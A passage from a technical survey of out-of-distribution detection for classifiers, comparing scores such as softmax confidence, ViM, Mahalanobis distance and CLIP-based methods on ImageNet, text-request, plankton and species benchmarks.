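PLUS and the five scores leave the classifier unchanged. Vaze and colleagues argued that improving the classifier could work as well as using a specialised detector. They trained a small standard network for longer, with more varied distortions of the training pictures and slightly softened labels. On Tiny ImageNet, with 20 known and 180 unseen classes, MSP reached an AUROC of 82.7%, compared with 57.7% in earlier work. Maximum logit reached 83.0%, and a leading specialised method with the same training improvements reached 82.5%.

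Across several small datasets, accuracy on known classes and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95. That figure combines easy datasets such as digits with hard ones such as Tiny ImageNet, so it partly reflects that classification and detection are both easier on digits. The ImageNet results avoid this problem. On the hard set, the correlation was 0.88 across different types of network and 0.99 among ResNets. The ViT didn't fit the trend, but its pretraining had included some of the "unseen" classes.

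Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration. A calibrated network is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%, and more accurate networks should tend to be better calibrated. But calibration concerns known classes, and their argument also assumes that unseen classes receive low confidence, which near-neighbour classes often don't. The link may also exist because a network needs fine detail to classify a thousand classes accurately. A network that can tell similar breeds apart has learned features that the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks did not need.

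The paper found that a well-trained classifier with maximum logit can match or beat specialised methods, so it cautiously concluded that the evidence was insufficient to reject the idea in its subtitle, that a good classifier is "all you need". Later results support a narrower version of this idea. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the number of NINCO pictures MSP missed fell roughly linearly as accuracy rose. When they gave each network its best detector, the relationship disappeared, and the networks trained only on ImageNet's thousand classes all performed about equally.

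Evidence from 2026 supports this. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, detection eventually fell as accuracy rose. Shin and Kim's ViT classifies about 81% of ImageNet pictures correctly and their ResNet-50 about 76%, yet MSP detects near-OOD pictures better on the ResNet-50. Higher accuracy therefore often helps softmax confidence detect unseen classes within one family of networks, but it is a poor guide for choosing between types of network or training methods.

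Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, later found that outlier exposure, the best method on standard benchmarks, struggled on larger ones, while scores that depend on the size of the features consistently looked promising. But two such scores, maximum logit and energy, do worse than MSP on both near-OOD and far-OOD pictures with Shin and Kim's transformers.

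Training can also make feature length more informative. *BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) mixes the features of two known classes to create artificial unfamiliar examples, and trains the network to give these shorter features than real pictures. The paper reports better near-OOD detection than methods that leave the classifier unchanged, with no loss of accuracy, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet. The artificial examples lie between known classes, but a near-neighbour class may lie inside one, as the dogs did among the cats.

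### New classes and new styles

A detector can also score well by responding to style rather than class, if the OOD pictures come from another source. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built their test set to separate the two effects. They took pictures from ImageNet-21K, so that known and new classes had gone through the same collection process. They removed every class above or below a known one in the WordNet tree, then spent 20 hours selecting classes that people can tell apart from the known ones. They left out violas, for example, because people confuse them with violins. The test set has 31,807 pictures from 637 classes.

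The study tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. The first two columns below give the AUROC for separating new classes from ordinary ImageNet pictures. The last column gives the AUROC for separating new classes from the artwork of known classes in ImageNet-R. A figure below 50% in that column means that the detector usually rates a known class in a new style as more likely to be unseen than a new class.

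| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD against ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% | 36.9% |

On OpenImage-O, which comes from a different source, ViM beat MSP by more than four points. On ImageNet-OOD that advantage disappeared, and none of the nine scores beat MSP by even one point. All of them did worse than chance against ImageNet-R, and the newer ones did worse than MSP.

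Artwork might be further from the training pictures than new classes are, so Yang and colleagues also compared pictures at similar distances, measured with the features of a separate network. Energy, ViM and a third newer score, ReAct, still responded more strongly to artwork than to new classes. They also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, which the network still recognised with 98% confidence. By ViM's score, the original photograph was more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD, but the zoomed-in version was more familiar than only 62%.

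One test used networks with random weights. These networks have learned no classes, so detectors should perform at chance on them, and on ImageNet-OOD every detector did. But the detectors rated heavily blurred pictures as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. Part of their response to style must therefore come from simple properties of the picture that are unrelated to what the network has learned.

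They also found that maximum logit slightly beats MSP because it gives misclassified ImageNet pictures higher familiarity scores, while ranking new-class pictures almost exactly as MSP does. In the husky example, maximum logit accepts the picture even if the network labels it a malamute. Accepting such pictures raises the score for detecting new classes but lowers it for catching errors. When Yang and colleagues counted ordinary mistakes as inputs to reject, MSP scored 86.9% and maximum logit 84.1%.

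ImageNet-OOD provides little evidence about detection on the closest unseen classes, because it excludes many of them. Yang and colleagues left out cases they considered ambiguous, such as a cat shown to a classifier of dogs and vehicles, which could be a new class or an unfamiliar example of "animal". They also left out all living things, because WordNet classifies them inconsistently.

Shin and Kim's results on SSB-hard, which contains unseen classes close to ImageNet's, show much the same pattern for convolutional networks. On the ResNet-50, the largest lead over MSP among the 18 scores is less than one point on SSB-hard and more than eight on OpenImage-O. These sets differ in both the source of the pictures and the closeness of the classes, so the comparison cannot show which matters more. On the ViT, relative Mahalanobis with normalised features beats MSP by four points on SSB-hard,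 so the convolutional result doesn't apply to every architecture.

### Which scores suit which networks

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared families of scores on convolutional networks and a ViT, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Their measures count all errors among the inputs a detector accepts, including mistakes on known classes as well as inputs from new ones. Probability-based scores such as MSP were best at finding mistakes on known classes for both types of network. For unfamiliar images further from the training data, scores based on distances and class boundaries did best on convolutional networks. On the ViT, GradNorm, which measures the size of a gradient computed from the network's output, was among the consistently competitive scores.

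The larger ImageNet tests support only part of this. NNGuide, a nearest-neighbour score that did well on their convolutional networks, reaches 77.5% on near-OOD pictures with Shin and Kim's ResNet-50 but only 57.3% with their ViT. GradNorm scores 39.3% on that ViT, well below chance. The two studies differ in their known classes, their training and what they measure, so a score recommended in one may do poorly in the other, even on the same type of network.

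How a model is trained can also reverse the ranking of detection scores. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that maximum logit and energy clearly beat MSP on NINCO with the ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K. With Shin and Kim's ViT, both scores are clearly worse than MSP.

The performance of ASH, which trims and rescales the features before computing a score, varies widely between networks. It has the best near-OOD result of the 18 scores on the ResNet-50, at 78.2%, but reaches only 53.2% on the ViT and 46.5% on Swin-T. GEN, which measures how spread out the softmax probabilities are, is a safer choice because it beats MSP on all three networks, by 1 to 3 points on near-OOD pictures and about 5 on far-OOD ones.

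A detector that does well on near-neighbour classes can still miss obvious faults. Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested plain black, white and grey images, like those a broken or covered camera might produce. With a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, Mahalanobis distance and ViM accepted all of these images, while MSP rejected them all.

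## Models pretrained on far more classes

The ResNet-18 that gave dogs and cats nearly the same features was trained on only three classes, aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it could separate without using features of the muzzle. Many developers now start from a pretrained model, which has learned from a huge and varied collection of pictures. Such a model may have learned to distinguish dogs from cats because the difference was useful in its earlier training. A developer can use the model frozen, with its parameters unchanged, or fine-tune it, which means continuing to train it on the classes of interest.

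In the influential early paper *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Stanislav Fort, Jie Ren and Balaji Lakshminarayanan fine-tuned large vision transformers on the known classes and then measured an image's Mahalanobis distance to each class. This sharply improved the separation of CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, a standard near-OOD test in which some classes look alike, such as CIFAR-10's dogs and CIFAR-100's wolves and foxes. They argued that fine-tuning the whole model was important for such tests, but this requires labelled images and a separate copy of the model for each task.

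### Frozen models without labels

In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested whether newer models still need fine-tuning or labels to detect unfamiliar inputs. They tried 59 pairings of a frozen model with a task, 51 with pictures and 8 with text. Most of their vision results come from DINO, a series of models that learn from pictures without labels. They fitted two very different detectors to the features of known pictures, without using class labels.

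The first is a global Mahalanobis distance, the one that the relative Mahalanobis score subtracts. It measures how far a picture's features $z$ lie from the average of all known pictures, whereas the version used on the dogs had a separate centre for each class. In the earlier two-feature example, cats averaged (6, 0) and trucks (−6, 0), so with equal numbers of each the global centre is (0, 0). A picture at that point would get a distance of zero and be treated as familiar, although it is far from both cats and trucks. The detector therefore relies on the model to place unfamiliar pictures outside the whole cloud of known ones.

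The second detector, ReSCOPED, examines the features locally. It trains a small diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from the features of known pictures. In doing so, the diffusion model estimates $s(z)$, the direction and rate at which the data become more common around a point. The detector compares the size of this slope with how quickly it changes:

$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert s(z)\rVert^2}{-\mathrm{Tr}(\nabla s(z))}$$

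If 1,000 features follow independent standard bell curves, $T$ is the squared length of $z$ divided by 1,000. Almost every known input has a squared length near 1,000, so its $T$ is near 1. The centre, where $T = 0$, has the highest probability density, but real inputs almost never fall there because nearly all the volume lies further out. ReSCOPED records which values of $T$ are common among known pictures and flags inputs with uncommon values, whether high or low.

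Li and colleagues object that this kind of typicality depends on the quantity measured. The average of the 1,000 values is close to zero for nearly every known input, so the centre looks typical by that measure.

The table gives the AUROC for three sizes of DINOv3, the newest in the series, with the global detector first and ReSCOPED second. The known classes are CIFAR-10 in the first column of results and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, in the other two.

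| Model size | CIFAR-100 | SSB-hard | NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 86.4% / 86.4% | 71.4% / 61.7% | 70.0% / 61.2% |
| Base | 92.3% / 91.9% | 79.5% / 82.9% | 80.0% / 83.8% |
| Large | 97.0% / 96.9% | 86.5% / 85.5% | 90.8% / 91.0% |

With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the unseen ones, ReSCOPED reached 94.3% on the large model. Barkley and colleagues describe this result as close to that of the fine-tuned transformers. It is due mostly to the features. SCOPED, an earlier version of the detector that works on the images themselves, scored 47.7% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, slightly worse than guessing.

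ReSCOPED also needed little tuning. Its main setting is the noise level at which it examines the features. With too little noise it reacts to trivial variation, and with too much it misses the differences that matter. The level was chosen by testing house numbers against celebrity faces, then kept for every other task. A broad range of levels around it worked well across the 59 pairings.

Newer models did not always do better on near-OOD pictures. With base-sized models and the global detector, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 was 89.5% for the first DINO, 95.2% for DINOv2 and 92.3% for DINOv3. The average over nine tasks rose with each generation, largely because the AUROC for house numbers went from 76.1% to 82.9% and then 99.0%. A developer who chose by the average would have picked DINOv3, even though DINOv2 did better on this near-OOD test.

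The SSB-hard and NINCO results are also less comparable with the earlier ones than they look. The large DINOv3 averages nearly 89% on these sets, while the best scores on networks with all thousand ImageNet classes averaged about 80%. Donuts are hard to detect as unseen only if bagels are among the known classes. Both sets were designed for the full thousand classes, so some of their classes may have no close neighbour among the 200 used here. The smaller list probably also removes some of SSB-hard's contamination, since an object from one of the other 800 classes no longer counts as known.

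### Requests outside an assistant's scope

The same problem arises in text. A banking assistant that handles requests to block a card or check a balance may receive a question about inheritance tax that uses much of the same vocabulary. CLINC150, a collection of requests to virtual assistants, tests whether a detector can pick out the ones matching none of the supported purposes. Barkley and colleagues averaged a frozen language model's features over all the words in each request, then applied the same two detectors.

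With BERT, a language model from 2018, the global detector reached an AUROC of 79.1% and ReSCOPED reached 81.5%. With the four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a much newer model, they reached 90.3% and 90.0%. The best fine-tuned BERT in the comparison scored 82.1%, so switching to a larger frozen model improved detection more than fine-tuning BERT did.

When the known data were film reviews and the unknown text came from other collections, ReSCOPED's score rose from 80.2% with BERT to 94.9% with the largest Qwen3, while the global detector's fell from 96.5% to 95.1%. The global detector could apparently pick up differences in subject and style easily even from BERT's features.

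Out-of-scope requests are a minority in CLINC150, so the global detector's precision, averaged over thresholds, was only 68% even with the largest Qwen3. That may be good enough for a first filter. ReSCOPED takes about 5.4 milliseconds per request on a consumer graphics card, and it can run after the model has read the request but before it starts to answer, so a system could refuse the request or pass it to a fallback. ReSCOPED can also update its score after each word of the request, although the score is unstable for the first few words.

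### What remains at the largest scale

Li and colleagues ran their oracle test on twelve models of increasing size, with ImageNet as the known data and ImageNet-OOD as the unseen classes. Larger models with more pretraining data learned more of the features that separate the two, but the improvement with scale was extremely slow. Even for the largest, the DINOv2 model ViT-G/14, the oracle fell more than 5 percentage points short of perfect. They say that no score based on these features can remove that error, but a linear oracle can't fully establish this, for the reason given in the analysis of the dog experiment.

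Practical scores did much worse than the oracle. On ImageNet-OOD, softmax confidence had an FPR95 of 77% with a ResNet-50 and 56% with the largest DINOv2. Maximum logit lowered the DINOv2 figure to 45%. Even with pretraining on a very large image collection, the model still accepted nearly half of the images from new classes, and the benchmark excludes many of the classes closest to the known ones.

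These results are compatible with those of Barkley and colleagues, because the two groups measured different things. The oracle shows how much separation a linear rule can find in the features, while the label-free detectors show how much a developer would get in practice, without pictures of the new classes. An oracle below 95% is consistent with detectors at 89%, and the models, known classes and test pictures also differ. Both groups found that larger models do better.

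The two studies disagree about what still limits detection. On ImageNet-200, the average gap between the two label-free detectors shrank from 9.3 points on the small model to 0.5 on the large one, and Barkley and colleagues infer that the choice of detector matters less as models grow. But two detectors can score alike because both leave out the same information. Li and colleagues found that restricting Mahalanobis distance to the best directions closed much of the gap between ordinary scores and the oracle, even for large models, though finding those directions again requires pictures of the new classes.

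More detailed features can also hurt detectors trained without labels. In an example from the same paper, the known data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A detector that captures the frequency of every breed will score any dog as less familiar than any cat, though both are known. If the task is to detect other animals, the detector should ignore breeds, but it can't learn this from the unlabelled pictures.

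### Comparing pictures with class names

CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, was pretrained on a large collection of pictures with accompanying text. It has one network for pictures and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector of length 1. Training moves a picture's vector close to that of its own text and away from those of other texts. A developer can then build a classifier by listing class names, without any training pictures. CLIP compares a new picture with a phrase for each name and picks the name whose phrase is most similar.

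The simplest detector for such a classifier, Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), applies a softmax to the similarities. If $z$ is the picture's vector and $r_y$ the vector for class name $y$, the score is

$$S_{\mathrm{MCM}}(x) = \max_{y \in \text{known}} \frac{\exp(z \cdot r_y/\tau)}{\sum_{y' \in \text{known}} \exp(z \cdot r_{y'}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a small constant that magnifies differences. Suppose the known names are "cat" and "dog", and a fox has a similarity of 0.22 to the first and 0.26 to the second. With $\tau = 0.01$, the exponents are 22 and 26, and the score for dog is 98%. CLIP's training data almost certainly contained foxes, but the formula has no place for them, so the fox gets the same confident answer as it did from the ordinary cat-dog classifier.

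NegLabel, a method from 2024, adds names that do not belong to any known class. Its score is the share of the total that goes to the known names:

$$S_{\mathrm{NegLabel}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{y \in \text{known}} \exp(z \cdot r_y/\tau)}{\sum_{y \in \text{known} \,\cup\, \text{negative}} \exp(z \cdot r_y/\tau)}$$

If "fox" is one of the negative labels and has a similarity of 0.30, the known names make up only 2% of the total and the detector rejects the picture. If the closest negative label is "badger", with a similarity of 0.23, the known names make up 95%.

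The way NegLabel chooses negative labels makes it more likely to mistake an unseen class for a similar known one. It takes its labels, usually 10,000 of them, from sources such as WordNet, and selects mostly words that are dissimilar to all the known names. This avoids rejecting dogs because of a label such as "puppy", but it also tends to exclude "fox".

*Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares both methods with its own on the OpenOOD tests for ImageNet's thousand classes. The last column gives the FPR95, the share of near-OOD pictures accepted.

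| Method | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD pictures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 60.1% | 84.8% | 79% |
| NegLabel | 75.2% | 94.9% | 69% |
| Prototypes learned during use | 85.8% | 97.7% | 53% |

Softmax confidence on ordinary ImageNet classifiers scored between 74% and 77% on the same near-OOD sets. Matching class names did considerably worse, and adding negative labels did only about as well. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, adding negative labels raised the far-OOD score from 76.0% to 89.7% but left the near-OOD score at about 71%.

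Hu and colleagues attribute part of the weakness to using words in place of pictures. They prove that the best reference vector for a class, under an ordinary classification loss with labelled pictures, is a weighted combination of picture vectors. A text vector usually has a part that no such combination can produce. If the rest of the text vector has length 0.8, its squared distance from the best reference vector is at least 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4, however the phrase is worded. This minimum drops to zero if the picture vectors span the whole space, as those from a large and varied collection might, so the proof doesn't establish how large the gap is in practice.

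The method starts with the text vectors and adjusts them during use. If NegLabel gives a new picture a score of at least 0.95, the method treats the picture as known and moves the reference vectors of the known classes. If the score is 0.05 or less, it moves the vectors that represent unseen classes instead. It does not use pictures that score in between. The method needs no labels, and it raised near-OOD AUROC by more than ten points over NegLabel.

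But the picture of a fox that scored 95% because "fox" was missing would count as known and pull the dog vector towards foxes. The method also needs pictures of unseen classes to learn about them. A benchmark supplies thousands, while a deployed system might receive only a few.

### Unseen birds and neighbouring breeds

Near-OOD averages cover many kinds of classes, so a split within one group of animals is a more direct test. *PWLR* (Jia and Wang, 2026) divided 200 bird species into 100 known and 100 unseen, and 37 cat and dog breeds into 18 known and 19 unseen. It tested three newer image-text models, SigLIP2, DFN2B and PE-Core. The table gives the AUROC for MCM, then its FPR95, which is the share of unseen pictures accepted.

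| Model | Birds | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 | 84.9%, 64% accepted | 93.5%, 38% accepted |
| DFN2B | 91.0%, 44% accepted | 92.6%, 34% accepted |
| PE-Core | 91.0%, 46% accepted | 96.6%, 17% accepted |

Negative labels slightly lowered the AUROC in all six cases. They can help on varied pictures, since one of the 10,000 words may describe the picture, but a word chosen for being unlike every known bird is unlikely to describe another bird.

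Jia and Wang's method, PWLR, uses a chat model in advance to describe how similar known classes differ. For each class and each of its likely rivals, the chat model is given example pictures and writes short phrases about visible details that favour the class. PWLR keeps a phrase only if an image-text model matches it more strongly to pictures of that class than to pictures of the rival and of other known classes. At run time, it compares the phrases with nine crops of the new picture. It accepts a class only if the whole picture suits the class and the details favour that class over its rivals.

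On the bird split, PWLR raised NegLabel's AUROC by 0.2 to 0.7 points, depending on the model. The best combination of method and model still accepted 41% of the unseen birds. Small gains are to be expected, because the phrases separate known classes from each other. A phrase that favours bagels over pretzels, such as "a ring with one hole", fits a donut just as well.

Results on NINCO look much better when the known data has only 100 ImageNet classes. MCM on SigLIP2 reached an AUROC of 94.9%, and PWLR with negative labels reached 96.1%. But an unseen object has far fewer known classes to resemble among 100 than among the full 1,000, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the methods would work with a classifier trained on all of them.

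Fine-tuning an image-text model on the known classes can make it worse at detecting unseen ones. In *Beyond Raw Similarity*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2026) adapted CLIP to ImageNet's thousand classes using a few labelled pictures of each. Its AUROC on NINCO fell from 74.0% to 71.7%. Adaptation had improved the match between known pictures and their names, but the same changes could also make pictures of a new class match those names more closely.

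MM-Log therefore keeps both the original and the adapted vectors. It compares each of the two picture vectors with each of the two text vectors, then adds the four similarities. This raised the AUROC on NINCO to 83.4%, although the method still accepted 59% of the pictures at the usual threshold. On the plants of iNaturalist, the AUROC was 97.5% and the method accepted 11% of the pictures.

Adding only the original and adapted similarities gave 72.1%, so the mixed comparisons were essential. They lower the score when adaptation has moved a picture's vector far from its original position. For example, if the two picture vectors are 60 degrees apart, the total cannot exceed 4 × cos 30°, or about 3.5 out of 4. Tamang and colleagues note that this proves only that disagreement lowers the score, not that new classes cause more of it. The score would not fall for a donut that resembles a bagel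 in both versions of CLIP.

### When pretraining included the class

A class can be missing from a classifier's list and still appear in its pretraining data. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that softmax confidence generally detected ImageNet-OOD better as ImageNet accuracy rose, but the results varied more above about 75% accuracy. For some models, the AUROC jumped with almost no change in accuracy. These models were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which is also the source of ImageNet-OOD's images.

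For such models, "unseen" means only that the developer left the class off the final list. Testing on these classes is realistic for many uses. A shop that wants to recognise its own products, for example, will mostly receive pictures of other common objects, which were probably in the pretraining data. The model's features may then already separate the new class, and the detector has to flag that the picture shows something not on the list.

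The results are much weaker evidence about things that did not exist or had no pictures online when the model was pretrained, such as a new product or a newly discovered species. The model may then have the same problem as the cat classifier, because pretraining may not have produced the feature that distinguishes the new class from its neighbour. A model with more varied features is more likely to have one that works, but a benchmark of familiar objects can't measure how likely. It is also hard to find out which classes the training data contained if the model was trained on web pictures.

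In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) define which concepts are out-of-distribution (OOD) by what a model recognises instead of by a list of classes. They measure the similarity between each picture and a phrase naming its concept, such as "a photo of a fox". If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the model is considered to recognise the concept; otherwise, the concept counts as OOD for that model, whatever the training data contained.

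Each model needs its own threshold because similarities have different scales. The researchers took 2,000 background pictures from four standard datasets, found each picture's highest similarity to any of the benchmark's concepts, and set the threshold so that about 5% of the pictures exceeded it. A fox picture counts as recognised if its similarity to "fox" exceeds the threshold, even if its similarity to "coyote" is higher, so recognition in this sense doesn't require the model to name the animal correctly. A model might also rank "fox" first among all the concepts but fall just below the threshold, in which case the fox doesn't count as recognised.

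### OODConceptBench

Luo and colleagues used this definition to build OODConceptBench, a benchmark of 560 concepts in seven categories, including recent changes, fictional things, culturally specific objects, unusual viewpoints and fine-grained textures. They collected pictures through web search and image generation, then filtered them with OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32. Two filters removed pictures similar to ImageNet's thousand classes or to a set of rarer ones, which left 30,752 pictures in the full set. A third filter selected the hard subset, the 14,285 pictures with low similarity to their own concept.

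The hard subset is therefore hard by construction for the model used to select it. All 37 image-text models in the study recognised fewer concepts there than in the full set, so the difficulty carries over to other models. Some of the difficulty may come from wrong labels, however. The researchers did not remove irrelevant search results by hand, and a picture that doesn't show its supposed concept is likely to have a low similarity to it, so the third filter would keep the picture. Web pictures make up 48% of the full set and 62% of the hard subset, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

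The table gives the average share of pictures whose concept the models recognised, grouped by the year of the model's release.

| Release year | Full set | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 61.6% | 22.8% |
| 2022 | 73.6% | 48.4% |
| 2023 | 62.9% | 41.1% |
| 2024 | 74.6% | 51.4% |
| 2025 | 72.5% | 52.4% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that later models do not necessarily recognise more. But the yearly averages are a poor measure of progress because they depend heavily on which models each year includes. Three of the five models from 2021 are versions of CLIP ViT-B/32, the model used to select the hard pictures, and they recognised only 11% to 15% of the hard subset. The other two recognised 36% and 37%. Much of the apparent jump in 2022 is therefore due to how the hard pictures were selected.

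The 2023 group includes models from DataComp, a project that trained CLIP-type models on datasets of different sizes. The smallest recognised 1.3% of the full set and the largest 79.4%, so the small ones lower that year's average. The group also contains the best model in the study, EVA02-L/14, with 79.8% on the full set and 59.6% on the hard subset. The DataComp results suggest that training scale matters much more than release date, although the larger models also divided the picture into smaller patches.

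Fine-grained textures, the category closest to the near-neighbour problem, had the lowest recognition on the hard subset, at 24.6% averaged over all models. Fictional and synthetic things had the highest, at 68.9%. Between 2024 and 2025, recognition fell in five of the seven categories on both sets, even though the overall average on the hard subset rose slightly.

Failing to recognise a concept is also different from failing to detect that it is new. In a separate test with cats and dogs as the known classes, a confidence-based detector did about equally well on the full set (AUROC 83.0%) and on the hard subset, whose concepts were difficult to recognise (83.1%).

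All 37 models produce similarities instead of written answers. A multimodal chat model can name an object that isn't on the list, or reply that none of the listed classes fits. OODBench, another benchmark from 2026, asks large vision-language models what a picture contains. But according to Luo and colleagues, it keeps the categories fixed and changes only how they look, so it tests covariate shift. Neither benchmark measures how often a chat model would decline to label a fox if its only choices were "cat" and "dog".

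## Species and skin diseases missing from the training set

Classifiers of species or diseases regularly encounter unseen classes close to those they know, because no catalogue of species or diseases is complete. *TerraIncognita* (2025), a benchmark for species discovery, notes that a vast number of insect species remain undocumented. An undocumented moth usually looks much like a known species.

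Training sets can also lack classes that experts know well. In most collections, a few classes supply most of the pictures and hundreds of others have only a handful each (a long-tailed distribution). Developers often leave out the rarest classes because there are too few pictures to learn from. The uncommon classes they keep are also a problem, because a detector trained on few examples of a species can't learn how much that species varies.

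### Plankton at a water intake

*Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (Han, He and colleagues, 2025) divides 92 categories of pictures from Daya Bay in southern China into three groups, according to the needs of marine monitoring. The 54 known classes are common or important, such as jellyfish, which can clog the cooling-water intakes of nuclear power stations. The 26 near-OOD classes are related to the known ones but rarer or less important. The 12 far-OOD classes are mostly bubbles, particles and body fragments.

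They trained nine networks on the known classes, tested 22 detectors, and reported each detector's result on the network where it performed best. The table gives the AUROC, then the FPR95, which here is the share of pictures from unseen classes that the detector accepted.

| Detector | Related plankton (near-OOD) | Bubbles and particles (far-OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| ViM | 96.3%, 23% accepted | 97.6%, 14% accepted |
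| Nearest neighbours | 94.9%, 33% accepted | 95.2%, 28% accepted |
| Energy | 94.7%, 24% accepted | 87.5%, 57% accepted |
| MSP | 94.4%, 35% accepted | 93.5%, 37% accepted |
| Mahalanobis | 93.4%, 45% accepted | 96.7%, 21% accepted |

These near-OOD results are far better than those on ImageNet, and softmax confidence (MSP) even did slightly better on related plankton than on bubbles. This is probably partly because the division between near- and far-OOD classes reflects ecological importance and kinship more than appearance. For example, the near-OOD group includes fish larvae, although no known class is a fish.

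Other unseen classes are very close to known ones. Among the shrimp-like animals, types A, B, D and F are known, while types C and E are unseen. Among calanoids, a group of small crustaceans, types A and B are known, while types C and D are unseen. Some pairs may even be the same animal in different states. For example, "Cyclopoid Type A" is unseen, but "Cyclopoid Type A with egg" is known. Han and colleagues report one result for all 26 classes together, so their figures don't show which of these look-alikes the detectors missed.

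Choosing the best network for each detector by its test results also inflates the reported scores. ViM's near-OOD AUROC ranged from 86.8% on a vision transformer to 96.3% on a DenseNet, a type of convolutional network. On a ResNet-18, softmax confidence scored 93.9%, higher than ViM's 91.9%.

### False blooms and vanishing species

Marine biologists usually classify plankton pictures to estimate how much of each kind is in the water, and errors that always go the same way can distort that estimate badly. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, trained a classifier on ten of the 20 categories in a Baltic Sea collection, using features from a frozen DINOv2. Its average confidence on pictures from the other categories was 71%, and it was more than 90% confident on 28% of them. The classifier consistently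 assigned particular unseen categories to particular known ones, so the errors did not cancel out and could make a known species appear to be blooming.

Rejecting more pictures can make the estimate worse. Chen and colleagues measure the distortion of a community as

$$\mathrm{OSCD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K+1}|\hat{p}_i - p_i|$$

where $p_i$ is the true share of group $i$, $\hat{p}_i$ is the estimated share, and the extra group holds everything unknown. Suppose a sample is 60% copepods, 20% water fleas and 20% an unseen animal that the network takes for a water flea. A strict threshold catches 95% of the unseen animals but also rejects 40% of the known ones.

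| | Copepods | Water fleas | Unknown | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 60% | 20% | 20% | |
| No rejection | 60% | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Strict threshold | 36% | 13% | 51% | 31% |

The strict threshold removes the false bloom but makes the copepods seem to have declined. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in all three collections. When they set the softmax threshold to catch 95% of pictures of unseen classes, the estimates were badly distorted, mainly because the detector rejected so many known animals.

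They then chose the threshold that gave the least distortion on validation communities, which they simulated by drawing 500 pictures at a time. In two collections, this worked better than a threshold that accepts 95% of known pictures. In the third, from a Swiss lake, the 95% threshold was already close to the best. The method depends on the validation communities resembling those in the water.

### Combining nineteen measures

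No single score works best everywhere, so *COOD* (Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2024) combines 19 of them, including softmax confidence, the length of the feature vector, and several distances to the 30 most similar training pictures. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, learns from known and OOD pictures how to weigh these measures.

One of the measures counts the weighted steps in the species tree between the classifier's label for a picture and the label suggested by the 30 similar training pictures. Two thrush species of the same genus are close together in the tree, so confusing them is a minor disagreement. If the classifier labels a picture as a bird and the similar pictures show plants, the labels are far apart and the picture is more suspicious.

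The tests covered three collections, the most relevant of which involves a classifier for 972 kinds of vertebrate found in Norway. Hogeweg and colleagues set the threshold to reject only 1% of the known pictures that the classifier labelled correctly, a stricter limit than the usual 5%. The table gives the share of other pictures rejected at that threshold.

| Pictures | COOD | Softmax confidence |
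|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pictures without organisms | 94.6% | 55.3% |
| Norwegian organisms other than vertebrates | 91.3% | 57.7% |
| Vertebrates not found in Norway | 65.7% | 28.7% |
| Known vertebrates confidently mistaken for a distant relative | 15.1% | 8.1% |

COOD more than doubled the detection rate for foreign vertebrates, the near-neighbour group, to 65.7%, but still missed about a third of them. The test had only 230 such pictures, so that rate has a margin of error of about six points.

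The tests on the other two collections, one with eight broad groups of organisms and the other with 8,142 species, used only ImageNet pictures without organisms. COOD caught 85.8% and 83.3% of these pictures, while softmax confidence caught 19.3% and 54.3%. These results don't show how well COOD detects look-alike species.

The forest also had an advantage over an ordinary detector, because it was trained on about four fifths of the 1,123 pictures of foreign vertebrates and tested on the rest. It therefore learned how this kind of novelty affects the 19 measures, and it might do worse on a kind missing from its training.

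### A separate boundary for each species

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUBE*, use examples of unseen species more selectively. They argue that an unfamiliar insect is usually close to only one or a few known species, so the question should be whether it lies outside the boundaries of those species in particular. Each known species $c$ has its usual logit $z_c$ and a second "exit" logit $e_c$, which give the probability that a picture resembling species $c$ is actually something else:

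$$\pi_c = \frac{\exp(e_c)}{\exp(z_c)+\exp(e_c)}$$

During training, the method uses pictures of auxiliary species, which are not on the classifier's list. It finds the known species that each one most resembles and raises the exit logits of those species only. If a moth gets a logit of 5 for its closest known species and an exit logit of 6, the probability that it is something else is 73%, no matter how little it resembles the other species. At run time, the method also compares the picture directly with the auxiliary species and checks the prediction against a model trained on species names.

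Tan and colleagues tested CUBE on the Central American part of Open-Insect, a benchmark whose known species are moths. The table gives the AUROC for three groups of unseen species.

| Training and detector | Moths from the same region | Moths from elsewhere | Other insects |
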